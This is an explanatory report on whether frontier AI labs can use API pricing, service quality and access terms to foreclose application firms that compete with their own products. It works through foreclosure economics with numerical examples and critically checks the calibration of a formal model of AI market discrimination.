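# Can frontier AI labs use API prices and access terms to shut out competing application firms?

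## Model providers that compete with their own customers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large AI models and sell access to other companies, which use the models to build products such as coding tools, legal research software and customer-service agents. The three also sell their own products, such as the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Some of these compete directly with their customers' products.

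A company that sells both an input and a finished product containing it is vertically integrated. This is common and often harmless. Microsoft competes with developers who write programs for Windows, and Amazon competes with the merchants on its site. But such a company could use its control of the input to harm rivals who depend on it, which competition economists call foreclosure. Foreclosure is total if the company stops supplying a rival, and partial if it makes the supply more expensive or worse so that the rival competes less well.

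In the AI case, the supplier is the model provider, a company that trains a model and sells access to it. The few providers with the strongest models are also called frontier labs. The customer is the application firm, whose product runs on a model it buys access to. There are many application firms and few providers. The venture firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together held almost 90% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026).

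### One request, from the user to the model and back

Suppose a programmer asks Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent inside it, to fix a bug. Cursor gathers the relevant files, adds its own instructions and sends all the text to a model provider, say Anthropic, through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to a model that another company runs. The model sends back text, perhaps a request to see another file. Cursor fetches the file, adds it to the earlier text and sends everything again. This can repeat dozens of times before the programmer sees a finished change. Engineers call the software that runs this loop a harness.

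The programmer pays Cursor, usually by the month. Cursor pays Anthropic by the amount of text sent to and from the model. Anthropic pays cloud companies for computing, and they buy the chips. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a policy proposal from Vanderbilt University, describes this chain as four layers (chips, cloud, models, applications), each dependent on the ones below.

The layers overlap, and Google has a business in all four. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in OpenAI. An application firm can also buy Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, in which case the cloud company bills the firm.

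### What an application firm pays

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates at about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Application firms pay for the input tokens they send and the output tokens the model writes, and output costs more. In late November 2026, Anthropic's strongest generally available model cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI charged the same for its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

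Agents would be very expensive at those rates, because a harness sends the same files and instructions repeatedly. Providers therefore store text they have already processed and charge less to reuse it, which is called prompt caching. Reading a million cached tokens costs $0.20 on Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the price of fresh input, and $0.40 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Putting text into the cache costs more than ordinary input. Anthropic's standard charge is 1.25 times the input price to keep it for five minutes and twice the input price to keep it for an hour.

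Anthropic illustrates its billing with a one-hour coding session that uses 50,000 input tokens, 40,000 of them from the cache, and 15,000 output tokens. At Fable 5.2 prices the session costs about 69 cents, leaving aside the charge for filling the cache:

| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 10,000 | $8.00 | $0.080 |
| Cached input | 40,000 | $0.20 | $0.008 |
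| Output | 15,000 | $40.00 | $0.600 |
| Total | 65,000 | | $0.688 |

Without the cache it would cost $1.00. With the cache, it would cost $0.696 on GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two suppliers would charge almost the same.

An application firm that charges $20 a month pays $13.76 in model fees for a customer who runs 20 sessions like this one, and $20.64 for a customer who runs 30. It loses money on the second customer even before paying staff. Real agent sessions can be far larger than this one. A modest change in the provider's price or cache discount can therefore decide whether an application firm makes a profit on its heaviest users.

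An application firm's terms depend on more than the list price. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge half price to customers who can wait for the answer, and double the standard rate for faster output. Anthropic also sets rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can make and rise through three tiers named Start, Build and Scale. It negotiates volume discounts case by case, so what a large application firm pays is not public. A firm that needs more than Scale allows has to ask the sales team, and so ends up negotiating its capacity with a company that may sell a rival product.

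### What a subscriber to the provider's own application pays

The providers sell their own applications mainly through flat monthly subscriptions. Anthropic's Pro plan costs $20 a month in the US (Anthropic, *What is the Pro plan?*), and its Max plan costs $100 for five times the usage (Anthropic, *What is the Max plan?*). Both include Claude Code. OpenAI sells three Pro plans, at $100, $200 and $500, all with Codex (OpenAI, *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*).

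Subscribers pay a flat fee for use up to a limit. Most of Anthropic's paid plans have one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets every week. Subscribers who reach a limit can continue by paying standard API rates, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. Those on Max and higher plans also get priority access when traffic is high.

Anthropic states the allowances as multiples (Max is five times Pro) and reserves the right to add further limits, so the price per token can't be calculated from the published terms alone. The allowance can also change while the price stays the same. In September 2026 OpenAI reduced the usage included in new $200 subscriptions and delayed the same cut for existing subscribers until October 29. OpenAI justified the cut by saying its models had become more efficient. If so, the amount of work subscribers can do may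 have fallen by less than the allowance did.

Application firms sell subscriptions too, but they have to buy the model usage they resell. An answer in a thread on Cursor's forum, *Question about Sonnet 4 costs and the Ultra plan*, described a $20 plan that included $20 of model usage and a $200 plan that included $400, with some bonus usage on each. The answer dates from when Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, was in use, and Cursor has probably changed the terms since. If Cursor measured usage at list prices and paid those prices, it would have broken even on a $20 subscriber who used all the included usage and lost $200 on a $200 subscriber who did the same. To make money, it would have needed discounts from its suppliers, cheaper models, or subscribers who used less than they paid for. Anthropic faces the same problem with heavy users of Claude Code, but it pays only for the computing behind each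 extra token, while Cursor pays for the computing plus whatever margin Anthropic adds.

### Where supplier and rival overlap

Coding is the clearest case. Cursor already ran largely on Anthropic's models when Anthropic launched a competing tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Brookings reports that by early 2026, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools, totaling over 70%. SpaceX, which has its own model, Grok, bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Anthropic was still supplying Cursor the following month, according to the market research firm IDC (2026), even though Cursor competed with Claude Code and now belonged to the owner of a competing model.

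OpenAI's Codex competes with GitHub Copilot, whose first version, in 2021, ran on an OpenAI model. Copilot's owner, Microsoft, is also one of OpenAI's largest investors, so anything OpenAI did to weaken Copilot would hurt a part-owner of OpenAI.

The legal software start-up Harvey builds on OpenAI's models, among others. Ramzanali and Rajan note that OpenAI's investment fund holds a stake in Harvey, which they think gives OpenAI a reason to favour it over other legal start-ups. But OpenAI now also offers a version of Astra configured for legal work, at the same token price as the ordinary version and only to customers it has approved. Anthropic released legal and financial tools in February 2026, and shares in the information companies Thomson Reuters and RELX fell sharply. Brookings thought the fall was overdone because most law firms and banks would still want an outside vendor to check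 and maintain the software they depend on.

The list of competing products keeps growing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026), summarising a report by The Information, mentions 13 industry-specific tools from Anthropic, including Claude for Legal, Claude for Small Business and a set of agents for financial services. It adds that Anthropic used to warn customers before launching a product that might compete with theirs, and no longer always does.

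### Why providers sell applications at all

Anthropic says it may compete with application-layer startups in "select categories", according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups from “time to time”* (2026). Explanations of why it would do this usually start with the cost of infrastructure. Brookings cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI products would have to bring in $650 billion a year for investors to earn 10% on a projected $5 trillion of spending.

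The price of model access has been falling. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's strongest model in mid-2025, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. By October 2026, Opus 5.5, a much better model, cost $4 and $20. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were each priced a fifth lower than the previous version. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer, add to the pressure on prices. In *Edition 15* of his newsletter, the analyst Patience (2026) argues that these models can set the price for everyone else without winning much of the market. Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton quoted by Brookings, says that if selling models becomes a low-margin business, the providers need revenue from applications to pay for their data centres.

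This is plausible, but falling prices do not establish that margins are falling. The cost of running a model of a given quality has also fallen, and price lists do not show costs. A simpler motive is to repeat the great success of Claude Code.

The low-margin story is also hard to reconcile with the fear of foreclosure. If models are interchangeable, an application firm that loses one supplier can buy from another. A provider can shut firms out only if its model is hard to replace, and then it should be able to charge a high price for it through the API. Both descriptions can be true at different times or for different tasks, since a model may be hard to replace for the few months before competitors catch up, or for coding but not for summarising documents.

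### The provider's levers

A provider that wanted to weaken an application firm would have five things to work with.

- Price. This covers the list price, the cache discount and any private discount. The provider can also leave the API price alone and make its own subscription more generous, which squeezes the application firm from the other side.
- Service quality, meaning the speed, reliability, rate limits, context length (how much text the model can take in at once) and features a customer gets from the same model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and quietly reduced its performance for customers who were using it to build their own AI software or hardware. After protests it promised at least to tell customers when it was serving them a weaker model, as described in The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*.
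- Timing of access. The provider's own application can have a new model before the API does, or the provider can restrict the model to customers it has chosen.
- Contract terms. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to "build a competing product or service". The Google and OpenAI clauses that Brookings quotes are narrower and concern competing models.
- Termination. Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf in 2025, and OpenAI gave notice in August 2026, in OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), that it would stop supplying Cursor.

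All of these levers have ordinary uses. Providers run short of computing capacity and have to ration it, large buyers get discounts in most industries, and Ramzanali and Rajan accept that a provider may refuse to serve criminals or slow down spammers. Misuse is also easier to detect with some levers than with others. A termination is public within days, but an application firm whose answers start arriving a second later than they used to has no good way to tell whether the provider is favouring its own product or is short of chips.

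### Ability, incentive and effect

When a company wants to merge with a supplier or a customer, the European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ask whether the merged company would be able to foreclose its rivals, whether it would have an incentive to, and whether doing so would harm competition. The Commission set out this test in its 2008 guidelines on non-horizontal mergers. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly built their applications themselves, so there is often no merger to review, but the questions apply just as well to a company that reached the same position without merging.

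A provider's ability to shut out a rival depends on how much the rival's product relies on the provider's model and what else the rival could buy. Model fees can take up most of a $20 subscription, which suggests that a provider's terms matter a great deal. But bills from Anthropic and OpenAI are almost identical, which suggests that a provider has less power over an application firm that can switch without its product getting worse.

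A provider's incentive to drive away an application firm depends on whether doing so would be profitable. The provider loses the margin on everything the firm was buying, and recovers it only if enough of the firm's users move to the provider's own application rather than a third company's.

The question of effect is whether people who buy applications end up paying more or choosing among fewer and worse products. Harm to one application firm is not enough to show this, because competition law allows a provider to take customers from a rival by making a better tool.

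Most of the evidence on AI models bears on only one of the questions of ability, incentive and effect, so each has to be assessed separately. The clause in Anthropic's terms is evidence of ability, but weak evidence if customers can get an equally good model elsewhere. A generous subscription may be evidence of incentive, though a provider might also offer one just to keep up with other labs. Effect is the hardest to observe because it requires comparing the applications people can buy now with the ones they would have had if the provider had behaved differently.

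## When shutting out a customer pays: the economic theory

In the 1970s, lawyers and economists associated with the University of Chicago, among them Robert Bork and Richard Posner, argued that a company with a monopoly over an input can already collect all the available profit through the input's price, so it usually gains nothing by excluding the firms that use the input. If they were right, a provider with such a monopoly would have little reason to shut out an application firm that competes with it.

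Economists have spent the decades since working out when this is true. Their models are easier to follow with numbers, so this section uses worked examples. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of what any real provider earns.

### The single monopoly profit

Suppose one company has the only usable model, and serving one user of an application built on it costs $10 a month. Nobody would pay $70 a month for the application, but every dollar off that price attracts another 1,000 users. If the company sold the application itself, its most profitable price would be $40 a month. It would have 30,000 users and earn $30 a month on each, or $900,000 a month in total.

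Suppose the provider leaves applications to others and charges them $40 per user. If the application firms have no other costs and compete hard, they will sell at $40, and the provider will again make $900,000. It would gain nothing extra by driving them out and taking over their users, and could even lose money. If one firm's application is worth $5 a month more to users than anything the provider can build, the provider can profit from the improvement by charging that firm $45, but only while the firm is in business.

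This argument changed American policy. In 1972 the Supreme Court upheld a challenge to Ford's purchase of the spark-plug maker Autolite. Choi and Yi (1996), in *Vertical Foreclosure with the Choice of Input Specifications*, hold the Chicago criticisms largely responsible for the lull in enforcement against such mergers that followed. Salop (2017), in *Invigorating Vertical Merger Enforcement*, blames "an overdose of Chicago-School economics". Rey and Tirole (2007), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, instead credit the critics with forcing economists to find better reasons for worrying about foreclosure.

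The reasons arise where the argument's assumptions fail, as most of them do for AI models. The example has one provider, but businesses can buy from three major ones (Besanson, 2026, *The Inference Bottleneck*). Its provider charges everyone $40 and sticks to that price, while real providers negotiate discounts in private. Its application firms compete away their profits, which successful firms don't do in practice. The example also covers only one month. An application firm that survives may later build its own model or become the first large customer of a new provider, so an established provider might accept a loss today to protect its future position.

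The example's assumption that the provider can charge what it likes for the input does hold for AI labs, because nobody caps API prices. In regulated industries input prices are often capped, and Rey and Tirole explain that a company with a capped input price has a strong reason to degrade rivals' access and take its profit in the market where its prices aren't capped.

### Raising rivals' costs

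A company can gain from raising a competitor's costs without driving it out of business. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitors give up and then raises its prices. Predatory pricing costs the large company more than its smaller competitors, and the later profits may never come. Raising competitors' costs is profitable immediately, because they sell less and the company can then charge more or take some of their sales. It can also be cheap, since a mandatory product standard may exclude competitors at almost no cost to the company that wanted it.

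Their model has one dominant company and many small ones that take the market price as given. When the small companies' costs rise, they cut their output. If the dominant company keeps its own output the same, the market price then rises by

price rise = cost increase ÷ (1 + D ÷ (R × S))

where R is the small companies' share of the market, D is the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises by 1%, and S is the percentage by which the small companies expand when the price rises by 1%. If R is one half, D is 1 and S is 2, every dollar added to the small companies' costs raises the market price by 50 cents. The dominant company gains if its own average cost rises by less than that. If buyers would simply leave the market when the price went up, D is very large and the strategy brings in almost nothing.

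A company can raise its rivals' costs by charging them more for an input, which Salop and Scheffman call a vertical price squeeze. The company sells less of the input and loses some profit there, but makes up for it on the finished product. Salop and Scheffman accept in a footnote that a monopolist has no need to do this if its customers use a fixed amount of the input for each unit they sell, which is the Chicago case. They add that few industries work that way. AI applications don't, since a coding tool facing a more expensive model can send easy tasks to a cheaper one or include fewer files in each request. If a provider raises its token price, its customers will use fewer tokens, so it can't collect all the profit that way.

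Salop and Scheffman (1987), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, add that the company doesn't need market power in the traditional sense. It does need a way to keep rivals from avoiding the higher cost, though, and an application firm whose provider raises the price will look for another provider.

### When the customer can buy elsewhere

Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990), in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*, showed that withholding supply can pay even when there is another provider. Suppose labs A and B have equally good models that cost $10 per user to run, and two application firms buy from them. Competition between A and B pushes the price down to $10. Then A buys one of the firms and announces that it won't sell to the other for less than $16. B now has no competition below $16, so it charges $15.99. The independent firm's costs rise by almost $6 a user, and A's application takes some of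 its customers. B is better off too. A can't set its price too high, or B and the independent firm would do better to merge with each other.

Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, doubted that A would keep its word. Once B charges $15.99, A can offer $15.98 and earn almost $6 on each of the independent firm's users. That firm's costs would hardly change, so A's own application would lose almost nothing. B would respond with $15.97, and the price would fall back to $10. David Reiffen raised the same problem in 1992.

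Hart and Tirole also objected that B and the independent firm could agree on $10 per user plus a fixed monthly fee. The firm would pay more in total, but each extra user would still cost it $10, so it would compete as hard as before.

The point about fixed fees applies less to AI, because list prices are per token with no entry fee. The point about commitment is stronger, because a lab that refuses to supply a coding tool probably loses the revenue to another lab and is always tempted to win it back by resuming supply.

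Choi and Yi found that a provider can commit to not supplying other firms by designing its input around its own application, so that the input is of little use to anyone else. One of their examples is IBM's redesign of its mainframe connections in the 1970s, which made it harder to attach other companies' hard drives. A lab that trained its model to work well only inside its own harness would be doing something similar. The independent firm could respond by merging with the other provider, but Choi and Yi found that this would often leave the merged pair worse off, because the first provider would go back to a general-purpose input and competition would become stiffer. A provider could also commit itself by contract or through its reputation. A public notice of termination, like the one OpenAI gave Cursor, is harder to reverse quietly than a price.

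In the AI market, A and B would both have their own applications. Schutz and co-authors (2010) modelled several integrated companies, with telecommunications in mind, that compete on price to sell an identical input to an independent firm. Such competition normally drives the price down to cost, but they found that the price can stay above cost, especially when competition for end users is fierce. The company that supplies the independent firm earns something from each of that firm's users, so it tries less hard to take them away. The other integrated companies benefit from this restraint and may prefer to let the supplier keep the contract. So even three labs with equally good models might not protect application firms as well as three suppliers without their own applications would.

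### Secret discounts

Hart and Tirole's own theory starts from a different flaw in the Chicago argument. Even a provider with no competitors can collect the whole monopoly profit only if its customers trust it not to sell too much to their rivals.

Suppose the provider with the only usable model sells capacity in advance to two application firms. The provider would like each firm to serve 15,000 users, so that the price of the application stays at $40. Each firm would then be willing to pay $600,000 for its capacity. But once the first firm has signed, the provider and the second firm can make more money by privately agreeing on capacity for 22,500 users. The price drops to $32.50, and after computing costs they make $506,250 from the second firm's users, up from $450,000. The first firm has paid $600,000 for capacity that now brings in $487,500.

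The first firm expects this, so it won't pay $600,000. Each firm pays only what it expects to earn after the provider has made its most profitable deal with the other. In the example, each firm ends up with 20,000 users at a price of $30, and the provider makes $800,000. Rey and Tirole show that the problem gets worse as the number of application firms grows. With nine firms, the provider would make only $324,000.

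Owning an application removes the temptation to sell extra units to outside firms, because each one would now lower the price of the provider's own product. The provider supplies only its own application and makes $900,000, while users pay $40, up from $30. The Chicago critics were right that there is only one monopoly profit, but the provider may have to shut out other application firms to earn it.

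The harm is smaller if the independent firm can switch to an inferior model, and how much smaller depends on how close that model is to the provider's. Suppose serving a user with the second model costs $16, perhaps because it needs more attempts at each task. The integrated provider then keeps supplying the independent firm but charges it $16 per user, the most it can charge without the firm switching. The application's price rises from $30 to $32, and the independent firm serves 16,000 users, down from 20,000. If the second model costs only $10 per user, integration changes nothing and the price stays at $30.

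Hart and Tirole also considered a shortage, which matters for companies that keep running out of chips. A provider without enough capacity for everyone may integrate to reserve its limited supply for its own application. Users are no worse off at first, because they get the same total supply, but the independent firm loses. Prices rise only if that firm leaves the market and the other provider, left with a single buyer, stops investing.

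AI providers' discounts to large customers are secret, as the theory requires, but application firms pay for tokens as they use them, so a provider can't flood the market with capacity quite as it does in the example. Rey and Tirole describe a laboratory experiment by Martin and colleagues (2001) in which people played the parts of the companies. When offers were secret, output was often higher and profits lower than when offers were public, as the theory predicts. The difference did not always appear, and Rey and Tirole call the support partial.

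A rule that made the provider offer everyone the same terms would end the secret discounts, and application firms could then trust the provider not to undercut them. In the example, the price would rise to $40. Rey and Tirole conclude that non-discrimination rules can restore the monopoly power they are meant to limit, though not necessarily when another supplier competes. They are also sceptical of rules against margin squeezes, in which a company sets the input price so close to its own retail price that an equally efficient rival can't cover its costs. The integrated monopolist can comply by charging $40 each for the model and the application, and a rival that has to buy at $40 and sell at $40 still earns nothing.

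### Removing a double markup

Integration can also make applications cheaper. Suppose the monopoly provider sells to a single application firm at a plain price per user. Its most profitable price is still $40. But the application firm has no competitors, so it adds a markup and charges $55, and only 15,000 people buy. The provider makes $450,000 and the firm makes $225,000.

If the two merge, they charge $40, serve 30,000 users and make $900,000. The companies earn more and users save $15 a month. While it was independent, the application firm had no reason to care that its markup reduced the provider's sales. Economists call this problem double marginalization, and removing it is the main reason to think a model provider's move into applications might be good for users.

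The saving shrinks if application firms compete with each other, because competition already keeps their markups small. A provider can also get the same result without merging, by charging $10 per user and a large fixed fee. Hart and Tirole assume that companies do this, so their model has no double markups. The saving also applies only to the provider's own application, since competitors still pay the provider's markup.

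Salinger (1988), in *Vertical Mergers and Market Foreclosure*, analyzed how a merger between a supplier and a producer affects the price of the input when there are only a few companies at each stage. The merged company gets its input without a markup, so it makes more of the finished product. This takes sales from the remaining producers, who then buy less input, which tends to lower its price. But the merged company also stops selling the input to others, and having fewer sellers tends to raise the price. Whether the price rises or falls overall depends on how many companies there are at each stage.

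A cheap subscription to Claude Code or Codex is poor evidence of foreclosure, because a lab selling its own application can avoid adding separate markups for the model and the application, and that alone could explain the low price. Worse API terms for a competing firm would be better evidence, because a lab can avoid the double markup without them.

### What a cut-off costs and what it brings in

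Besanson bases his formal model of AI markets on the trade-off between the API profit a lab loses and the users it regains. A competition authority can quantify this trade-off.

Suppose the rival has 100,000 users. After computing costs, the provider earns $10 a month on each of them through the API and $30 a month on each user of its own application. If the provider cuts the rival off, it loses $10 on all 100,000 users, or $1 million a month. That includes users who stay with the rival, which now serves them with another company's model.

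The provider gains $30 for each user who switches from the rival's application to its own. Its total gain depends on the share of the rival's users who leave and the share of those leavers who choose the provider's application, which economists call diversion. Since $10 is a third of $30, the cut-off pays only if the product of the two shares is more than one third.

If 30% of users leave and 50% of those switch to the provider's application, the provider gains 15% of the original users. It gains $450,000 in profit and loses $1 million. If 90% leave and 60% of those switch, it gains 54% of the original users and $1.62 million, for the same loss.

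In the 30% case, the rival can switch to a model that is almost as good. Most of its users barely notice, so the provider loses a customer and gains little in return. The 90% case requires a model that is very hard to replace and users who see the provider's application as the natural alternative.

Some leavers will choose a third company's application that runs on the same provider's model. The provider still earns $10 on each of these users, so it loses nothing on them. The last column of this table assumes that 30% of leavers do this.

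| Users who leave | Leavers who reach the provider's application | Gain there | Result after losing $1 million | Result if 30% of leavers choose the provider's other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | $450,000 | −$550,000 | −$460,000 |
| 60% | 50% | $900,000 | −$100,000 | +$80,000 |
| 90% | 60% | $1,620,000 | +$620,000 | +$890,000 |

In the middle row, counting the provider's other customers turns a small loss into a small gain. A provider whose model runs most of the applications in a market therefore risks less by cutting one off than a provider with few other customers.

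The table leaves out some effects that could change the answer. Other application firms may fear being cut off too and move some of their usage elsewhere. If the provider earns $5 million a month from them, losing an eighth of their usage would eliminate the $620,000 gain in the bottom row. A chip shortage has the opposite effect, because the provider can resell the freed capacity. If it can immediately resell half at the same margin, it loses only $500,000 from the cut-off and breaks even when the product of the two shares is one sixth.

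Diversion also suggests that the customers most at risk are those whose lost buyers would switch to the supplier's own product. American Airlines owned Sabre, a computer system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Hart and Tirole report that in 1981 and 1982 American charged Eastern, which did not compete with it fiercely, 24 cents a booking. Delta, which competed with American at its Dallas hub, paid $1.32, and the price-cutter New York Air paid $2.00. Losing a booking fee hurt American less when the passenger was likely to fly American instead.

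### Raising the price instead

A provider that raises a rival's API price instead of cutting off its access keeps most of the API revenue, so it needs much less diversion to its own application to profit. Suppose the rival has 100,000 users and the provider raises the price until it earns $12.50 per user, up from $10. The rival passes the increase on, and 20% of its users leave. The provider gains $200,000 from the 80,000 who stay ($2.50 each) and loses $200,000 from the 20,000 who leave ($10 each). The increase is therefore profitable only if the provider has its own application and some of the departing users switch to it.

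A provider with its own application gets some of those users back. If 30% of those who leave choose it, the provider gains 6,000 users at $30 each, or $180,000 a month. A cut-off that drove out the same 20% of users would bring in the same $180,000 but cost $1 million. If the rival absorbs the increase, nobody leaves and the provider collects $250,000 more.

The rival may switch to another lab. Its users would then stay with it, and the provider would lose the full $1 million. With $180,000 to gain, the provider loses money on average from the price rise if the chance of a switch is more than about 15%. That chance depends on how easily application firms can change models.

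Making the service worse for the rival, for example by slowing it down, works similarly, except that the provider collects nothing extra from the users who stay. It loses $10 on each user who leaves the rival and gains $30 on each one who moves to its own application. As long as the rival doesn't switch providers, this is profitable if more than a third of the users who leave choose the provider's application, however few leave. If 10% of users leave and half of them choose it, the provider loses $100,000 and gains $150,000. If only a fifth choose it, the provider gains $60,000, which doesn't cover the $100,000 loss.

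## Formal models of AI model markets

The main strategy in Besanson's model is also to make the service worse for a rival, and the model gives a formula for the trade-off between lost API revenue and regained users. The paper's results for Google and OpenAI don't follow from that formula, but the reasoning behind the formula is useful.

### How well to serve a rival

The model has one provider, which sells API access and also owns an application, and a number of application firms that depend on it. Each user picks one application or none. An application's quality is a weighted average:

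quality = α × service from the provider + (1 − α) × the firm's own work

Service is a score from 0 to 1. The weight α is the share of quality that comes from the provider's service. Besanson puts α at 0.7 to 0.8 for coding and 0.4 to 0.5 for creative writing.

The provider first sets the API fee, the service its own application gets and the service its rivals get. Application firms see these terms and decide whether to enter. Those that enter decide how much to invest in their product and what to charge, and then users choose. When an application gets slightly worse, some of its users switch to the alternatives in proportion to each one's current popularity.

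The provider's most profitable choice leaves this gap between its own service and its rivals':

gap = [α × m × s_U × (1 − s_U + s) − p × ρ × η ÷ q] ÷ γ

The part before the minus sign is the provider's gain from favouring its own application. The provider earns a margin m on each of that application's users. The application has a share s_U of all users, and each rival has a share s. Improving service for the provider's application attracts users to it in proportion to s_U × (1 − s_U), and worsening service for a rival attracts them in proportion to s_U × s.

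The part after the minus sign is the API revenue at risk. Each rival pays a fee p and enters with probability ρ. The quality of service rivals receive is q, and ρ falls by η percent when q falls by 1%. The cost of providing good service is γ. When γ is high, the provider gives everyone worse service and the gap shrinks.

A provider discriminates more when its own application is very profitable or when applications depend heavily on the model, and less when API fees are high or rivals can leave easily. Falling API prices could therefore hurt application firms as well as help them, because a provider that earns less from a customer has less reason to serve it well.

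Worse service also hurts a rival indirectly. With fewer users, the rival earns less from improving its product, so it invests less and its quality falls further.

### Lock-in, routing and restricted models

Besanson extends the model in three ways. In the lock-in version, application firms spend money building on the provider's model and would later have to pay to switch. The provider treats all firms equally at the start, then worsens its rivals' service until they are almost ready to leave. For example, if a rival could earn $90,000 a month with another model but switching would cost it the equivalent of $30,000 a month, the provider can worsen the service until the rival earns just over $60,000 a month. Some firms expect this and never enter. Besanson and Celani write in a companion essay that policy discussions often call this pattern "open early / closed late".

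Another version covers assistants that pass requests to other companies' tools, for example to book a flight. The provider earns more if it picks its own tool, and its bias towards that tool grows with its margin, users' inattention and the difficulty of checking its choices. Microsoft seems to be an exception. It could steer many office workers towards one model, but in 2025 and 2026 it added Claude to its Copilot products alongside OpenAI's models. Besanson attributes this to competition and regulators' scrutiny.

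The last version covers a provider that reserves its strongest model for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. The provider's gain grows with the capability gap between the restricted and public models, and with the share of paying customers it excludes. Besanson expects this advantage to last longer than one from faster service, because competitors can match speed but can't get the restricted model. However, another lab could train an equally strong model. The proof assumes that the gain exceeds the revenue the provider loses by selling the model to fewer customers.

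### What the model leaves out

In the model, a rival pays one fixed fee however many users it has, but real application firms mostly pay by the token. Under the fixed fee, the provider can't raise a rival's cost per user, so it can't use price to weaken the rival. The provider also loses no revenue when a rival loses users but stays in business, so the model exaggerates the gain from slowing a rival down. The fixed fee is also why, in the lock-in version, the provider worsens service to the point where rivals would leave.

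*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats prices more realistically. A provider sets one price for running its AI model and another for fine-tuning it (training it further on a firm's own data). Two competing firms then decide how much data to use and what to charge, so the provider's prices affect the quality and price of what users buy.

Another simplification has the opposite effect, making the formula understate how much the provider can discriminate. Rivals in Besanson's model know before they enter how well the provider will serve them, but the paper also argues that discrimination is hard to detect. Rivals that can't detect it won't leave because of it.

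The most important simplification is assuming a single provider. Besanson argues that many customers are tied to one model even when others exist, but accepts that software for switching between models weakens this argument. Switching enters the formula only through η, which also has to account for rivals going out of business. No one has estimated η, and the paper sets it at 0.5 and tests values from 0.2 to 0.8.

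### Checking the calibration

Besanson reports a gap of 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI. The paper's tables omit the market shares, so readers can't reconstruct these figures from the tables, although Besanson says they can in principle. Readers can still calculate the largest gap that any market shares would allow.

Google's inputs are α = 0.80, m = 0.40 and γ = 1, so its gain from favouring itself is 0.32 × s_U × (1 − s_U + s). Market shares can't add up to more than 1, so s_U × (1 − s_U + s) is at most one half, which it reaches when Google and a single rival each have half the users. Even before subtracting any API revenue, the gain is then 0.16, well below 0.27. With the 20 rivals the paper assumes for Google, the gain is at most 0.084.

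The paper sets p at 0.15 and both ρ and η at 0.5. With these values, solving the model for the service that rivals get gives an API term of at least 0.19, so the gap is negative at any market shares. The table shows the limits for both companies.

| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Gap reported in the paper | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Largest possible gain from favouring itself, one rival | 0.16 | 0.19 |
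| Largest possible gain from favouring itself, 20 rivals | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Largest possible gap, one rival | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Largest possible gap, 20 rivals | −0.11 | −0.10 |

Taken literally, Google and OpenAI would serve their rivals better than themselves, which Besanson calls implausible.

Part of the problem is that Google's margin of 0.40 doesn't seem to be the same quantity as the model's m. In the model, each firm adds a markup, m, of 1 ÷ (1 − its market share) to its cost, so m can't be less than 1. The 0.40 comes from Alphabet's accounts and analysts' estimates, and seems to be profit as a fraction of revenue.

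With the model's implied markup, a gap of 0.27 is possible if Google's application has about 57% of users, and the gap is positive once that share passes about 25%. The mechanism therefore still works after the correction, but the size of the gap depends on a market share that the paper doesn't report.

For coding tools, the gap depends heavily on the market share estimate. The paper recommends watching Claude Code but doesn't calculate a gap for it. With the paper's figure of 54% for Claude Code's share of AI programming tools, an α of 0.75, 20 rivals and the corrected markup, the formula gives a gap of about 0.22. Brookings estimated that the three leading tools had roughly equal shares, which would give Claude Code about a quarter of the market and a gap of about zero.

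The result is just as sensitive to how readily rivals switch models. Even with a 54% share, the gap disappears if η is about 2.3, meaning that a 1% drop in service quality drives away 2.3% of rivals. That value is far outside the range the paper tests, but plausible for firms that can change models easily.

The ranking of companies is no more reliable than the numbers. Besanson says it depends mainly on margins and on a score for how many products each provider owns. That score is 0.92 for Google and 0.70 for OpenAI, but it doesn't appear in the formula. With the paper's margins and equal market shares, the formula puts OpenAI above Google. Besanson also chose several inputs, including η and γ, so that gaps would fall between 0 and 0.3. Besanson presents the results as a comparison of risks, not as estimates, but they may not be reliable even as a comparison.

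The paper's welfare figures are weaker still. Besanson estimates that discrimination costs $66 billion a year, within a range of $35 billion to $95 billion, by multiplying numbers of users by an assumed loss of $8 to $25 each. This assumes discrimination is already happening, although the paper acknowledges that public data don't measure it systematically. The table also lists the largest item, losses to Google users, as $45 billion, but five billion users losing the stated $12 each would lose $60 billion. The paper suggests its proposed neutrality rules would save $40–55 billion a year, an estimate that rests on the same assumptions.

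### When a provider and an application firm merge

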